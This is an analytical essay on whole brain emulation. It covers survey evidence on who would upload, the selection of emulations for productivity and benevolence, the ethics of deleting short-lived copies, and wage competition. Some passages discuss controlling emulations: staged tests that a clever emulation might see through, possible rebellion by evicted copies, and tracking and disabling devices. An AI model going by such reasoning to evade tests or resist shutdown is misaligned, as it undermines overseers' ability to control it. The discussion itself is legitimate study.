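Later research gives some support to the hopeful reading. Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015), in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, followed 39 patients for six years. According to the summary in *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, nearly 75% reported a stable or better quality of life, and their quality of life at the end did not correlate with how disabled they were at the start. Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023) note in *Understanding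 the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, a review of such studies, that patients report a better quality of life than carers and relatives assume. People who imagine life as an emulation may likewise underestimate how good it would be.

This analogy fails at an important point, because locked-in patients have lost most of their movement but not their bodies. They still breathe, digest food and can feel pain. The *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome* found that 49% of its 51 patients reported pain. An emulation with a poor body model might have the opposite problem. It could speak and move freely but feel little or nothing from inside its body, and the patients' experience provides little evidence about that case. An emulation with a convincing virtual body would be much less cut off than the patients are.

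### Human values and other people's interests

An emulation inherits all of the scanned person's traits, including cruelty, envy and the desire to dominate. In *3. Uploading*, an essay in a series on AI and ethics, Roger Dearnaley criticises the assumption that an upload would be safe because it has human values, which Joseph Stalin also had. Dearnaley distinguishes between having human desires and caring whether other people get what they desire. If everyone reliably cared about other people's desires, he argues, societies would never have needed locks or law enforcement.

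He accepts that most people have a conscience and a sense of fairness, which their emulations would inherit. But even very good parents have interests of their own. An agent that wanted only what was best for others would be unlike any human, so a faithful scan could not produce one. Emulations' interests would also conflict with one another, as people's do. How cruel or kind emulations were would depend partly on whose brains the makers chose to scan.

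Dearnaley also claims that uploading would be more dangerous than artificial intelligence, because the first uploads to make themselves far more intelligent could dominate everyone else. This assumes that uploads can greatly improve their own minds, which Hanson's scenario rules out. The point about benevolence assumes only that the copy is accurate. One reader replied that researchers with full access to an emulated brain could monitor and edit it until it was safer than an unfamiliar artificial network, though he called the idea "pretty dystopian". In that case, the emulation would be safe because researchers edited and controlled it rather than because its mind was human.

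Scanning a kind person would still leave some doubt about how her emulation would behave. Her past shows only how she behaves with ordinary abilities, among people who can refuse her or call the police. Dearnaley observes that very few autocrats have governed in their citizens' interests, though he allows that the people who become autocrats may not be typical. Even if an emulation inherited her character exactly, neither she nor anyone else would know what she would do with a thousand copies of herself, thinking a thousand times faster.

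## Whose brains would be scanned first and copied most

If emulations keep the scanned person's character, the character of an emulation population depends on whose brains the makers use. People would first volunteer or be chosen for a scan, and customers would then decide whose copies to rent. A trait can help at one stage and hurt at the other. A dying person has little to lose from a scan that may fail, but an employer may prefer a copy of someone healthy and at their most capable.

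### Who would agree to a scan

Scanning would probably destroy the first volunteers' brains, and they might get nothing in return. BroBible's *Neuroscientists Think We Will Be Able To Upload Our Brain* quotes a survey of 312 neuroscientists. The median respondent gave about a 40% chance that someone could, even in theory, make a successful emulation from the structure of a preserved brain. Answers varied widely, according to Gizmodo's *This Survey Asked Neuroscientists If Memories Can Be Extracted From the Dead*, and the median predicted date for a human emulation was 2125.

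Suppose a volunteer thinks her scan has a 40% chance of working and cares only about her own future. She breaks even if life as an emulation would be worth 2.5 times (1/0.4) as much to her as the life she gives up. If she also thinks there is only a 50% chance that the emulation would be her, it would have to be worth five times as much. Someone with a month to live could easily accept that, but a healthy forty-year-old would have to expect a very long or very good life as an emulation, or not mind the risk much.

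Early volunteers would tend to be old or ill, tolerant of risk, and confident that a copy preserves what matters about them. This prediction will probably hold as long as scanning destroys the brain and nobody is forced to undergo it. Risk tolerance would matter less if the makers scanned only people who had already died, because someone who arranges to have her brain preserved after death gives up little more than money. She would still need some reason to think the result worth paying for.

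Belief in surviving as a copy is fairly common, at least among philosophers. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, cites a survey about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third of the philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that he survives, and slightly fewer thought that he dies. These answers concern a single copy, though, not the thousands that a popular emulation would have.

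Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, showed 128 people film and game clips about two fictional uploads, then asked about their own wishes. They report that the number of people who would upload if their bodies were dying has grown in recent years. Participants saw staying in touch with loved ones as the main benefit. Just over half wanted a physical body afterwards, and life as an avatar in a virtual world was the least popular option. If the early jobs were in virtual offices, the people willing to take them would also be unusual in accepting a virtual life.

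Volunteers might also be rich. Futurism's *Why are we not surprised?* describes a survey by a consultancy and a venture-capital firm in which 41% of the wealthiest Americans, but 19% of those on lower incomes, said they would have their minds put into a computer. The article gives no sample size, so this is weak evidence. The cost of a scan would probably have a larger effect than this difference in willingness, unless employers paid for it.

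### Who approves of uploading

Most of the research on attitudes to uploading comes from a group at the University of Helsinki. In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (2018), Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues gave 952 people in four samples a short story about a scientist who puts tiny machines into his body. The machines replace his neurons one at a time and copy their functions to a computer. His body collapses and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants then rated statements such as "There was nothing wrong with the scientist's actions" on a seven-point scale.

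The table shows how many points higher or lower approval was for each extra point on a seven-point trait scale, after adjusting for the other traits in the analysis. Purity means how far someone treats chastity and decency as moral matters, and sexual disgust covers reactions to things like overhearing strangers having sex. The American study measured disapproval, so the table reverses the signs of its results.

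| Sample | People | Familiarity with science fiction | Concern for purity | Sexual disgust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American online workers | 268 | +0.10 | −0.25 | not reported |
| Visitors to a Finnish library | 160 | +0.24 | −0.27 | not measured |
| Visitors to the same library, second study | 221 | +0.29 | −0.27 | −0.20 |
| Members of Finnish student associations | 303 | +0.21 | −0.14 | −0.17 |

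These effects are modest. Approval would differ by 0.6 to 1.7 points between the lowest and highest possible scores for science fiction. It made no detectable difference whether the scientist moved into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain, or whether his heart stopped.

In the second library study, people who feared death more approved more of uploading. Laakasuo and colleagues also report that people who condemn suicide were more approving, and conclude that the public sees uploading as a way to extend life. However, they say higher scores on their suicide scale mean greater acceptance of suicide. If that description is right, people who accept suicide were more approving of uploading.

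*The dark path to eternal life* (Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues, 2021) tested a fear from the literature on AI risk, that callous people would be the keenest to upload and would use their new abilities to dominate others. Its 1,007 participants, native English speakers recruited online, read the story. Approval had a correlation of 0.18 with Machiavellianism, a cold and calculating readiness to manipulate people, and 0.15 with psychopathy, but none with narcissism. Approval correlated more strongly with sexual disgust (−0.32) and with a willingness, in moral dilemmas, to harm one person in order to save several (0.26).

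The group had predicted that psychopathy would matter. That link disappeared when they revised their statistical model, so they replaced psychopathy with Machiavellianism, and the model fit better. The paper's abstract calls this model preregistered, but the main text correctly labels it exploratory. The result needs to be replicated in a new sample before anyone relies on it.

The effect is small even if it holds up. With a correlation of 0.18 and normally distributed traits, the most approving tenth of people would average about 0.3 standard deviations above the mean in Machiavellianism, higher than about 62% of the population. In the first library study, none of six broad personality traits, including honesty-humility, predicted approval, but an effect this small would often go undetected in a sample of 160.

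Approval varied more clearly with religious belief. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023), an exploratory analysis of the same 1,007 people, found average approval of 4.58 out of 7 among those who expected no afterlife, 4.21 among the uncertain and 3.91 among believers. People who felt their lives mattered in the grand scheme of things also approved less.

These surveys measured approval of a fictional scientist's decision to upload himself, not willingness to volunteer. Respondents risked nothing by approving, and the story guaranteed that his upload would work. Someone might think he had every right to do it without wanting to do the same, and a dying woman might think it wrong and do it anyway. The researchers deliberately chose a story with only one version of the scientist, so the answers don't show who would agree to exist as a thousand copies. Thornton and colleagues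 add that the 2018 and 2021 samples leaned towards the well educated. The actual volunteers might also be a tiny and unusual minority, and averages across a thousand respondents would reveal little about them.

### Whose copies customers would want

A tiny minority might be enough. Hanson told Horgan that most ems would descend from "a few hundred humans", the ones most productive in the em economy. Oesterheld, in *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, a set of notes that draws heavily on *The Age of Em*, gives the earlier figure of about 1,000 copy clans. (A copy clan is all the emulations descended from one scanned person.)

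There would probably be so few because copying removes the limit on how much work one person can do. The best tax lawyer in a city can take only so many clients, so the second-best gets the rest. If anyone could rent a copy of the best lawyer, and her copies needed no more hardware than anyone else's, the second-best would have to charge less or find a different speciality. Many specialities would remain, which is presumably why Hanson expects hundreds of clans instead of one.

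An early start could also help a clan. Shulman expects firms to test educational methods on many copies of one emulation and keep whatever works. Some of those methods would suit only the mind they were developed on. The first person to receive that investment might stay ahead of a naturally more gifted person scanned ten years later.

Even if few people agreed to be scanned, firms could still find exceptionally productive workers to copy. Suppose only one person in a thousand would accept a scan, and that willingness is unrelated to productivity. Firms would then choose their best 1,000 workers from seven million people instead of seven billion, which would lower the cutoff from about 5.1 standard deviations above average productivity to about 3.6. But all of those workers would be people who had agreed to a scan, and selecting for productivity would not remove the beliefs that led them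 to agree.

Customers would probably want people who were willing to work for little pay and could accept that their short-lived copies would be ended. Besides being conscientious, calm and extraverted, Hanson expects ems to be intelligent, because productive people tend to be. According to Oesterheld's summary, Hanson also expects ems to be cooperative, patient, rational, law-abiding and in favour of trade with foreigners, because intelligent people tend to have these traits.

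### Whether today's averages carry over

The inference about patience takes two steps, from productivity to intelligence and from intelligence to patience. Suppose, for illustration, that the first correlation is 0.5 and the second 0.3. If productivity and patience are linked only through intelligence, their correlation is 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.15. People chosen for being five standard deviations above average in productivity would then be about 0.75 standard deviations above average in patience. But if other factors also link the two traits, the same starting figures allow any correlation between them from about −0.68 to 0.98. Researchers would have to measure that correlation directly, preferably among exceptional workers.

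A trait that helps ordinary workers doesn't necessarily distinguish the best from the very good. Diligence may separate a good lawyer from a bad one, but the best few hundred lawyers in the world may all be diligent enough and differ mainly in talent. Extreme orderliness could even be a disadvantage, if it made someone slow to abandon a failing plan.

Emulation would also change what employers need. Shulman points out that human productivity varies greatly with tiredness, distraction and boredom. A firm could save an emulation's state at its most productive moment and start a fresh copy from there for each short job. He thinks this might multiply output several times on tasks that take less than an hour. Calm, conscientious people are valuable today partly because they do good work day after day, but this matters less to a firm that can keep restarting a worker from the same productive state.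 A brilliant but erratic person, whom few employers would tolerate now, might found one of the larger clans. Steadiness would still be valuable in long projects, where the worker has to remember earlier work.

Some of the traits also conflict. Oesterheld reports that religious people seem to be more productive but less innovative, so it is unclear whether ems would be more or less religious than humans. Hanson expects religions to adapt to the em world. Firms might want believers for routine work and sceptics for research, in which case the em population would include both. In the Helsinki results, believers in an afterlife approved of uploading the least. If they also volunteered less, the choice of whom to scan would favour sceptics even before employers chose whom to copy.

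Cooperativeness and competitiveness conflict in a similar way. Hanson infers the first from intelligence and uses the second in his argument about the sexes.

### Men, women and children

Hanson thinks em society may be mostly male, because workaholics tend to be men and men are more competitive. Small average differences can have large effects under such strong selection. Suppose men and women have the same spread on a measure of suitability for em jobs, but men average 0.2 standard deviations higher. Men would then outnumber women nearly three to one among people who score more than five standard deviations above the overall mean. If women had the same advantage instead, the ratio would be reversed.

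The prediction therefore depends on which sex has a slight edge in a quality nobody has measured. Working long hours is only part of that quality, and if em jobs also rewarded traits in which women had the edge, these could cancel or outweigh the male advantage. Even if there were more male ems than female ones, their society might not be particularly masculine. Hanson considers whether male ems might undergo a software equivalent of castration, which he thinks would make them more sympathetic.

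Hanson told Horgan that he himself was already too old to have a chance of founding a successful clan. He still expects most ems to be at a peak productive age of 40 to 50 or more. An em can be scanned young and gain decades of experience before its owners make most of the copies. The old and ill, who have the least to lose from a destructive scan, are therefore not the people firms would most want.

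Oesterheld writes that scanning children may become attractive because they would adapt more easily to the em world. He adds that this could favour ruthless countries and the children of psychopathic parents, who are more likely than other children to be psychopathic themselves. Children would probably be scanned later than the first adults, since Hanson thought early emulations might be unable to model a child's development.

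Oesterheld's worry about parents is strongest if the scan kills the child. A harmless scan would appeal to many ordinary ambitious parents, so psychopaths would no longer be overrepresented among the parents who chose it. The worry also assumes that the law lets parents decide. A ban would protect children in the country that passed it, but if child ems grew into better workers, countries without a ban would benefit. Oesterheld tentatively expects more regulation than Hanson does.

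### Choosing early emulations for their values

The makers of emulations could choose people for their values as well as their work. Shulman suggests shaping early emulations "in benevolent directions, through careful selection, testing, and cultivation". He wants this done early because he expects competition to push emulations towards inhuman values, and because the first emulations might come to govern the rest. Copies of a single saved emulation with suitable loyalties could serve as billions of identical officials and police.

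Testing could be much more thorough than it is for human candidates. The makers could run many copies of one emulation through staged situations, watch the activity of the simulated brains, and keep the original saved state to use if the copies passed. They could offer one copy a bribe, give another command over a thousand copies of itself, and tell a third that nobody was watching. These tests would partly address the concern from the previous section that a kind person's past does not show how she would behave with such powers. Some doubt would remain, because a clever emulation might suspect a test, and no staged situation could give it real, lasting control over the world.

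Selecting for benevolence as well as productivity would make the chosen workers less productive. If selectors chose 1,000 people from seven billion, weighting the two qualities equally, and the qualities were uncorrelated, those chosen would average at least 3.6 standard deviations above the mean on each. Selecting for productivity alone would raise its average to at least 5.1. The first group would still be extraordinarily able and kind by historical standards, but in an open market a rival who ignored benevolence could offer more productive workers. Shulman recognises that competition between countries would put pressure on any such national rule, so the makers would need either a long lead or an agreement that bound their rivals.

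The people choosing whom to scan and copy would also need to be trustworthy. The same methods that select for benevolence could select for obedience, and Shulman warns that uniform copies could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent totalitarian regime. Even well-intentioned selectors would have to decide what benevolence means. A socialist and a libertarian might agree that cruelty is bad but still choose quite different people.

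A few hundred people could not represent humanity, however the makers chose them. If the makers picked 300 people at random from the whole world, there would be about a 74% chance of including no one from a community that made up one in a thousand of the world's population. Volunteers would be less representative than a random sample, and the most productive volunteers less representative still. The makers could reserve places for people whom these two filters would exclude, though this would further reduce the group's productivity. But they could not make the group both fully representative and uniformly kind, because a representative group would include some cruel people, whom tests for benevolence are meant to exclude.

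## How being copied, paused and deleted changes attitudes to death and self

The first people to become emulations would have grown up expecting one life and one death. As ems, they would often make hour-long copies of themselves, called spurs, or find that they were spurs themselves. Hanson expects spurs to do most of the work in the em economy, so it matters a lot whether ems think of a spur's end as a death.

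### Copies that last an hour

A typical spur starts at the beginning of the workday with all of the original's memories, does its task, reports the result, and ends or retires before the day is over. Hanson bases his one-hour estimate on the fatigue figures quoted in *Book Review*, which are about 0.1% of performance lost per minute of work and 1% regained per minute of rest. At those rates, a worker needs six minutes to recover from the 6% she loses in an hour, or 24 minutes to recover from the 24% she loses in four. Rest takes up one-eleventh of her time either way, so there is no special reason to stop at an hour. Short stints are still better, because her average loss is about 3% over one hour but 12% over four.

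A spur that ends after its task needs no breaks, and it saves much more by not needing sleep or evenings off. Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three. An em that works 12 hours a day and spends a tenth of that time on breaks does 10.8 hours of work for 24 hours of hardware. A spur that only works therefore costs less than half as much for the same output, which is close to Hanson's lower figure. But whatever the spur learns is lost when it ends.

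Alexander gives the example of a surgeon who sleeps for one full night before her employer copies her. Each copy operates until it gets tired, finishes the operation it is on and ends, and another rested copy does the next one. In a stranger arrangement, the original spends every day on holiday while a thousand copies, made each morning, work for 24 hours and then end, so every copy remembers a life of constant holidays. For some jobs, it is useful that the copy ends. A police spur, for example, could search someone's private files, report only evidence of crimes and then end, so that nobody would learn what else it had read.

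### Whether a spur dies

In 1994, Hanson compared losing a copy to being too drunk to remember a party. The guest loses the memory of that evening but no earlier memories. In *The Age of Em*, he expects ems to see a spur as "a part of them they choose not to remember".

The philosopher Derek Parfit's view of survival makes this comparison easier to accept. Chalmers explains it with a case in which the two halves of a brain go on working in separate bodies. The two resulting people cannot both be identical to the original, because they are not identical to each other. Parfit held that the original is related to each of them in the way that matters, through continuity of memory and character, and that identity is less important. An em who agrees can make a spur without fear, because someone with her memories and plans will still exist that evening and only an hour of experience will be lost.

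The spur may see this differently at the end of the hour, because it has had thoughts the original never had and nobody will continue them. The drunken guest is in much the same position with memory, since the person who wakes the next day remembers nothing after a certain point in the evening. But the guest's brain survives the night, while the spur's program stops. Someone who thinks only psychology matters can still treat the two cases alike, unlike someone who thinks survival requires the same brain.

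Chalmers also presents the case for calling every such ending a death. He imagines an exact twin with the same conscious states. If someone killed him and spared the twin, he would die, and the twin's survival would be at most a consolation. On this view, a spur becomes a separate person as soon as it starts to run, and the original is only its twin.

Whether philosophers think a traveller survives when a machine destroys him and rebuilds him elsewhere depends heavily on their theory of identity. In the 2009 survey that Chalmers cites, 67% of those who favoured a psychological theory thought the traveller survives and 22% thought he dies. Among those who favoured a biological theory, 70% thought he dies and 12% thought he survives. The traveller's successor remembers everything up to the moment he stepped into the machine, but no successor remembers a spur's last hour, so a philosopher could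 consistently believe that the traveller survives and the spur dies.

The comparison with forgetting works better for some copies than for others. Suppose the original carries on while a copy of her ends after a minute, a day or ten years.

A minute-old copy of an emulation has had hardly any experiences of its own. In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, Wei Dai considers 100 identical simulations of our world whose operators are running out of money. They can shut down 99 of them, or gamble on a 1% chance of keeping all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all. On average one simulation survives either way, but Dai prefers the first option because extra identical copies seem to him to add little value. One commenter suggested that an additional copy matters only to the extent that it contains different information, in which case ending the minute-old copy loses almost nothing.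 But Bostrom, quoted in the same discussion, finds it implausible that torturing someone would be less wrong because an exact copy of the resulting brain state existed elsewhere.

A copy deleted after a day might have had a good idea or started a friendship. The closest human parallel is forgetting an evening, and people who have done that usually carry on without much distress.

The case is different for a copy that has run for ten years, which may have learned a profession, married and changed its mind about what is important. A woman who lost ten years of memories would think it a catastrophe, so comparing deletion to forgetting gives a strong reason not to delete this copy. If it married, its spouse would also lose someone whom the original could not replace.

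If each copy is a separate person, though, all three endings are deaths, and even the minute-old copy loses the future it might have had.

Hanson says it isn't clear whether an em's identity would fade gradually or in steps as copies grew apart. If it fades gradually, there is no point at which forgetting turns into dying. Ems might then have to agree on a limit to how long a spur can run, much as countries set an age of adulthood even though people mature gradually.

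### Pausing instead of deleting

A paused em is not lost if someone keeps its saved state. Chalmers thinks it natural to compare reviving a preserved brain to waking someone from a long coma, and restarting a paused em would be at least as close to waking up. An em that feared deletion might therefore accept a pause. That would depend largely on whether it trusted the promise to restart it, because a saved state that nobody runs again is little better for the em than deletion.

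A copy could also retire at a very low speed. If hardware cost is proportional to speed, a year at a thousandth of human speed costs as much as 8.8 hours at full speed. A copy that had earned wages for ten years could probably afford this. But a year of retirement for a one-hour spur would take nearly nine times as much computing as its task did. Unless savings grew very fast, most spurs could not pay to continue, though copies that had lived long enough to become distinct people could.

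### How acceptance could spread

Some ems would probably come to accept the ending of spurs through experience. An em that has made spurs every morning for years remembers being the one that continued each time, because no living em remembers being a spur that ended. Each new spur starts with the same reassuring memories, and would have them even if every previous spur had died.

Acceptance could also spread without anyone changing their mind. Alexander argues in *Book Review* that it hardly matters whether deletion is really death, because at least some ems would think it isn't, and those ems would volunteer for short jobs. Suppose 1% of ems accept spurs. Because spurs are cheap, these ems win more work and can afford more copies. Suppose also that their number doubles relative to the others in each round of hiring. They then outnumber the rest by 128 to 99 after seven rounds and make up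 over 99% of the population after fourteen.

This calculation doesn't depend on whether ending a spur is a death. If each ending is a death, the result is a population of ems who are calm about dying every day and mistaken about what is happening to them. Widespread acceptance of deletion among ems would therefore be very weak evidence that it is harmless.

A spur, or short-term copy, leaves no descendants when it ends, so selection can only act through the original, who keeps the earnings and makes the next copies. The spur's attitude still matters, because customers would avoid a clan whose spurs begged for more time or tried to escape. But customers would be paying for how spurs behaved, whatever the spurs believed about death. Caplan, on Econlib, expects firms to copy humble, uncomplaining workaholics, who might accept their end without protest even if they thought they were dying.

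The trend also depends on the law. If every copy had the right to go on running, spurs would lose most of their cost advantage, and ems would gain little by accepting deletion. If owners could delete copies against their will, an em's attitude to deletion would have less effect on whether it was copied, though owners would still prefer workers who didn't resist.

### When every copy of someone is at risk

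An em can accept the end of a spur much more easily than the end of every copy of itself. Shulman (2008), in *“Evicting” Brain Emulations*, imagines millions of copies of a programmer called Alice, all experts in one programming language. A new language replaces it, and copies of another programmer, Bob, offer to do the work for less. The Alices can no longer pay for their hardware and expect its owner to evict them. Shulman doubts that they would go peacefully. They might turn to politics or violence, and could find allies among the many other ems who expected eviction.

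Hanson replied in *When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap* that people with ordinary personalities in poor societies have accepted mass slavery, the killing of unproductive old people and the starvation of the poor. He thinks wealth lets people take death more seriously. These examples are weak evidence about the Alices, since a society can tolerate such deaths without the victims agreeing to them.

Comparing deletion to forgetting would not help the Alices much, because if all of them were deleted, no copy would be left to forget. Hanson's practical suggestions are more convincing. Owners could train a clan in several skills, so that it would not all become obsolete at once, and bring in replacements slowly, so that rebels would struggle to pick a moment to act. They could fit bodies with devices that track and disable them, or let other copies of the same em own the hardware and switch it off.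 If ems insisted, owners might have to guarantee them a slow retirement, though Hanson expects cultures that could avoid such guarantees to have an advantage. Shulman accepted that such methods might work, but concluded that the scenario requires powerful means of controlling ems.

### Deciding to create oneself

People cannot consent to being born, and their parents can rarely predict what their lives will be like. An em would usually be in a better position. According to Oesterheld, ems would mostly create copies to fill particular jobs, so they would often have to ask whether a specific life was worth living. Hanson gives the example of a contract lawyer who receives an offer to be copied. She might agree if she thinks the copy's wages would support a life worth having, provided she has no other feelings about there being more people like her.

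The copy would remember deciding to be copied. Oesterheld therefore expects ems to feel responsible for their own existence and to be less likely to resent it. He notes that some might still do so, as in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, which begins with a new copy who is unhappy to exist. A copy might also feel that it had made a bad bargain. In Hanson's example, the original keeps her possessions, her spouse and her job, while the copy starts with nothing and has to live on what it earns. The original could make the bargain fairer by imagining, before she agrees to it, that she is equally likely to wake up as either of them.

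Hanson expects ems who can veto copies to feel more strongly that they own their existence. An em whose owner copied it without asking would not remember having that choice, and could blame the owner.

Hanson argues that people who might exist would prefer a chance at a short life to no life. Shulman objects that people who do not exist cannot take part in a bargain. The lawyer's case is unusual because she exists before her copy does, has almost exactly the same preferences, and can bargain on its behalf. She can do this much better for an hour of familiar work than for ten years in an unfamiliar job, during which the copy's preferences may change.

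### Caring about the clan

If ems stopped caring much about the loss of single copies, they might start to care about their clan instead. Oesterheld expects that most would still want at least one copy to survive. He compares them to people who will sacrifice individual animals to save a species. A stronger form of this attitude could lead to the self-sacrificing groups that Shulman predicts.

Copying would also raise new questions about blame. Hanson suggested in 1994 that courts might punish all of a person's copies for a crime that any one of them committed, with insurance to cover the fines. Each copy would then have a practical reason to care how the others behaved. Religions would have to decide whether a copy's sins count against the original.

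But ems might also want to stand out from their copies. Hanson notes that identical twins who grow up together differ more from each other than twins who grow up apart, and he expects an em with a million copies to try even harder to be different. In *The Age of Em*, he suggests that ems would feel so secure in their clans that they would base their personal identities mostly on their jobs and teams. An em could feel attached to its clan and still want to differ from its copies, just as someone can be loyal to her family while trying to be unlike her sister.

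### Theft, materials and degrees of consciousness

An em that didn't mind deletion might still be terrified of theft because, as Hanson warns, pirates could turn one stolen copy into millions of slaves. He suggests that ems might prefer physical bodies whose skulls would destroy the brain if anyone broke in, and might be reluctant to travel as data. An em could consistently prefer destroying itself to being stolen, because it would lose only the experiences since its last saved state, whereas theft could create lives it would never have agreed to live.

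Hanson expects mind theft to provoke great moral outrage and inspire charities to fight it. But where wages barely cover the cost of hardware, thieves would make little from slave labour, because they would have to pay for the hardware too. They could still profit by stealing secrets, or by copying skills that an employer had paid a lot to develop. Some ems would presumably fear theft less, since Hanson expects a few to let anyone copy and run them.

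Oesterheld thinks it obvious that ems would be less likely than humans to judge a mind by what it is made of. An em that did so would have to think less of itself. Still, someone scanned while convinced that only living tissue can be conscious would wake up as an em with that conviction, and would have to give it up or doubt that her own feelings were real. Ems that rejected this prejudice could still favor minds that came from human brains over minds that engineers wrote from scratch.

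Ems might also think of consciousness as a matter of degree, because they would run at different speeds and some might be only parts of minds. Speed is the weaker reason. An em running at a thousandth of human speed would have fewer experiences in a calendar year, but each hour it experiences need not be less vivid than anyone else's. It would be unclear, however, how much experience remained in a partial mind without memory or emotion. Oesterheld warns that arguments like these should change anyone's probabilities by a few percentage points at most.

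### A game for twenty copies

Living among copies could also change how ems make decisions. Under causal decision theory, people judge an act only by its effects. Under non-causal theories, they also consider what the act shows about the choices of others who reason in the same way. The difference seldom matters for humans, because nobody has a close enough copy. Twins are rare, and Oesterheld points out that by their mid-twenties they have often had very different experiences. Most ems would have many copies, some made only hours earlier.

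He suggests making 19 copies of an em and having all 20 play a donation game. Suppose each player can give up 1 unit to give each of the others 0.2 units, and must choose without seeing what the others choose. If everyone gives, each player receives 19 × 0.2 = 3.8 units and gives up 1, for a gain of 2.8. If nobody gives, everyone gets 0. If only one player refuses, that player gains 3.8, and if only one gives, that player loses 1.

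Under causal decision theory, a player should refuse, because whatever the other nineteen do, refusing leaves her 1 unit better off than giving. But if twenty exact copies all refuse for this reason, they each get 0. A non-causal reasoner would notice that exact copies in the same situation will all make the same choice, so she cannot be the only one to refuse and get 3.8. She can expect 2.8 if she gives and 0 if she refuses, so she gives.

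The copies don't have to be perfectly alike. If p is the chance that another copy chooses as she does, whether she gives or refuses, her expected payoff is 3.8p − 1 if she gives and 3.8(1 − p) if she refuses.

| Chance that another copy makes the same choice | Expected gain if she gives | Expected gain if she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.80 | 0 |
| 90% | 2.42 | 0.38 |
| 75% | 1.85 | 0.95 |
| 63% | about 1.4 | about 1.4 |
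| 50% | 0.90 | 1.90 |

Giving is better when the chance is above about 63%. At 50%, her choice is no evidence of what the others will do, and she should refuse under both theories. A causal theorist would not accept the rest of the table as a guide to action. He would say that a player who gives gets evidence that the others will give too, but does not change their decisions.

Copies would become less alike as their experiences differed, but time since copying is only a rough guide to how often they would agree. Emulations may include random noise, so even a new copy who was evenly torn might choose differently from the original. Two copies with a firm principle of helping each other might still agree after ten years. Researchers could measure how often copies agree by restarting all twenty from the same saved state and playing the game again. Larger groups could tolerate more disagreement.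 With 101 players and the same payments, giving would be better whenever the chance of agreement was above 52.5%.

Oesterheld expects near-copies to deal with each other often and to learn quickly to use non-causal reasoning to their advantage. But he thinks this may not matter much in practice, because copies would often have ordinary reasons to cooperate, such as affection, reputation or a contract that punished refusers. Non-causal reasoning would matter most where copies could not communicate or make agreements. For example, if an employer separately offered twenty copies a low wage, each might refuse because she expected the others to refuse too.

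## What competition for work selects for

Twenty copies who held out for a better wage would succeed only if nobody else offered to do the work for less. In his 1994 article, Hanson argues that in most trades somebody would. His argument implies that wages would be very low and that most emulations would be copies of people willing to accept them, so emulations would tend to want what those people want.

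### The contract lawyer's minimum

Hanson's contract lawyer agrees to a copy only if its wages would support a life worth having, so there is a lowest expected income at which she would say yes. She needs no savings to make the copy, because an investor can lend it the price of its hardware. The copy can repay the loan from its wages, as long as enough remains for it to be glad that it exists.

Suppose the hardware for one em costs 100 a year, one able lawyer will work for as little as 110, and all the others want at least 500. While clients pay 500, each copy of the first lawyer earns 390 more than she requires. She keeps agreeing to be copied, and investors keep lending because the copies can easily repay them. Every copy adds to the supply of legal work, so the wage falls. Once it drops below 500, the other lawyers stop making copies and begin to leave the trade, but the first lawyer's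 copies keep multiplying until the wage reaches 110. By then there are more contract lawyers than before, and nearly all of them are copies of her. If some other trade still pays well above 110, investors will lend a few more copies the money to learn it.

In this example, a clan could agree to stop copying early and charge 499 if no rival would work for less than 500. Hanson therefore assumes that there are enough lawyers with low minimums that they cannot conspire to keep wages up. The wage would also fall if the copies of one lawyer decided separately, each reasoning that one more copy would hardly affect the wage. He expects some families of copies to centralise these decisions to control their prices, so wages might settle somewhat above the minimum.

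The reviewer at Bayesian Investor asks whether em wages would be 1% or 50% above subsistence, and thinks Hanson hints at 50%. At 50%, an em that earns 150 for a 12-hour day and pays 100 for a day's hardware covers the hardware with eight hours' work and can do as it likes with the other four. At 1%, it earns 101 and can spare about seven minutes.

Wages could stop falling because of people's values, if no capable em thinks another copy worth making. Otherwise they could fall to subsistence, the point at which worse conditions would reduce an em's output so much that it could no longer pay even for those conditions. Hanson accepts that few productive people today would work for subsistence wages, so values would stop the fall early if they stayed the same. But he doesn't expect them to, because the few who would accept such wages are the ones who multiply.

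In this argument, the wage means pay per piece of work, not per hour. A lawyer who accepts 110 a year but takes twice as long as her rivals costs clients 220 for a normal year's output, so she loses to a faster lawyer who wants 200. Competition favours ability combined with modest demands, and a very able em could ask for more and still get work.

Bill Woolsey, commenting on Caplan's second reply to Hanson at Econlib (2016), asked why ems would want there to be as many ems as possible. Human populations used to grow to the limit of subsistence because people wanted sex, but contraception now lets them have sex without having children. Hanson's argument, though, needs only a few ems who will agree to be copied and investors who can profit. Woolsey also asked what all these ems would be for. Hanson had already answered a similar question in the comments on Caplan's Econlib review, saying that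 a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist, which for ems means computers, energy and cooling. If demand for legal work were small, the wage would reach 110 with fewer copies, and the em population would be smaller, but the same lawyer would still dominate it.

### How fast the favoured type would spread

Evolution can already change human values in principle. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, a religious group in North America that averaged nine children per family for a century. He says small groups who value very large families might eventually dominate the population. But this takes many generations, and economies and cultures now change much faster.

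A copy needs no childhood or training, so the em population could grow as fast as factories produced hardware, if someone paid for it. Copies also inherit much more than children do. If half the variation in diligence is genetic, the children of two parents who are one standard deviation above average will average half a standard deviation above it, leaving upbringing aside. A copy of a lawyer as diligent as those parents would start with the full standard deviation, along with the lawyer's training, religious beliefs and work habits. Selection among ems would therefore act on everything a person had learned or come to believe, rather than mostly on genes, as it does among humans.

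A simple model shows how much the size of an advantage matters. The odds of a type are its numbers divided by everyone else's. If the favoured type grows by a factor of 1 + s relative to the others each time the population doubles, then after n doublings:

odds after n doublings = starting odds × (1 + s)ⁿ

A type that makes up 1% of the population has odds of 1 to 99. It reaches half the population when (1 + s)ⁿ = 99, so n = ln 99 / ln(1 + s).

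How long this takes depends on how often the population doubles. In his 2016 book, Hanson assumes that the em economy doubles every month. The bioethicist James Hughes recalls that, at a 2006 conference in Oxford, Hanson forecast a doubling every couple of weeks. The table assumes that the population grows with the economy.

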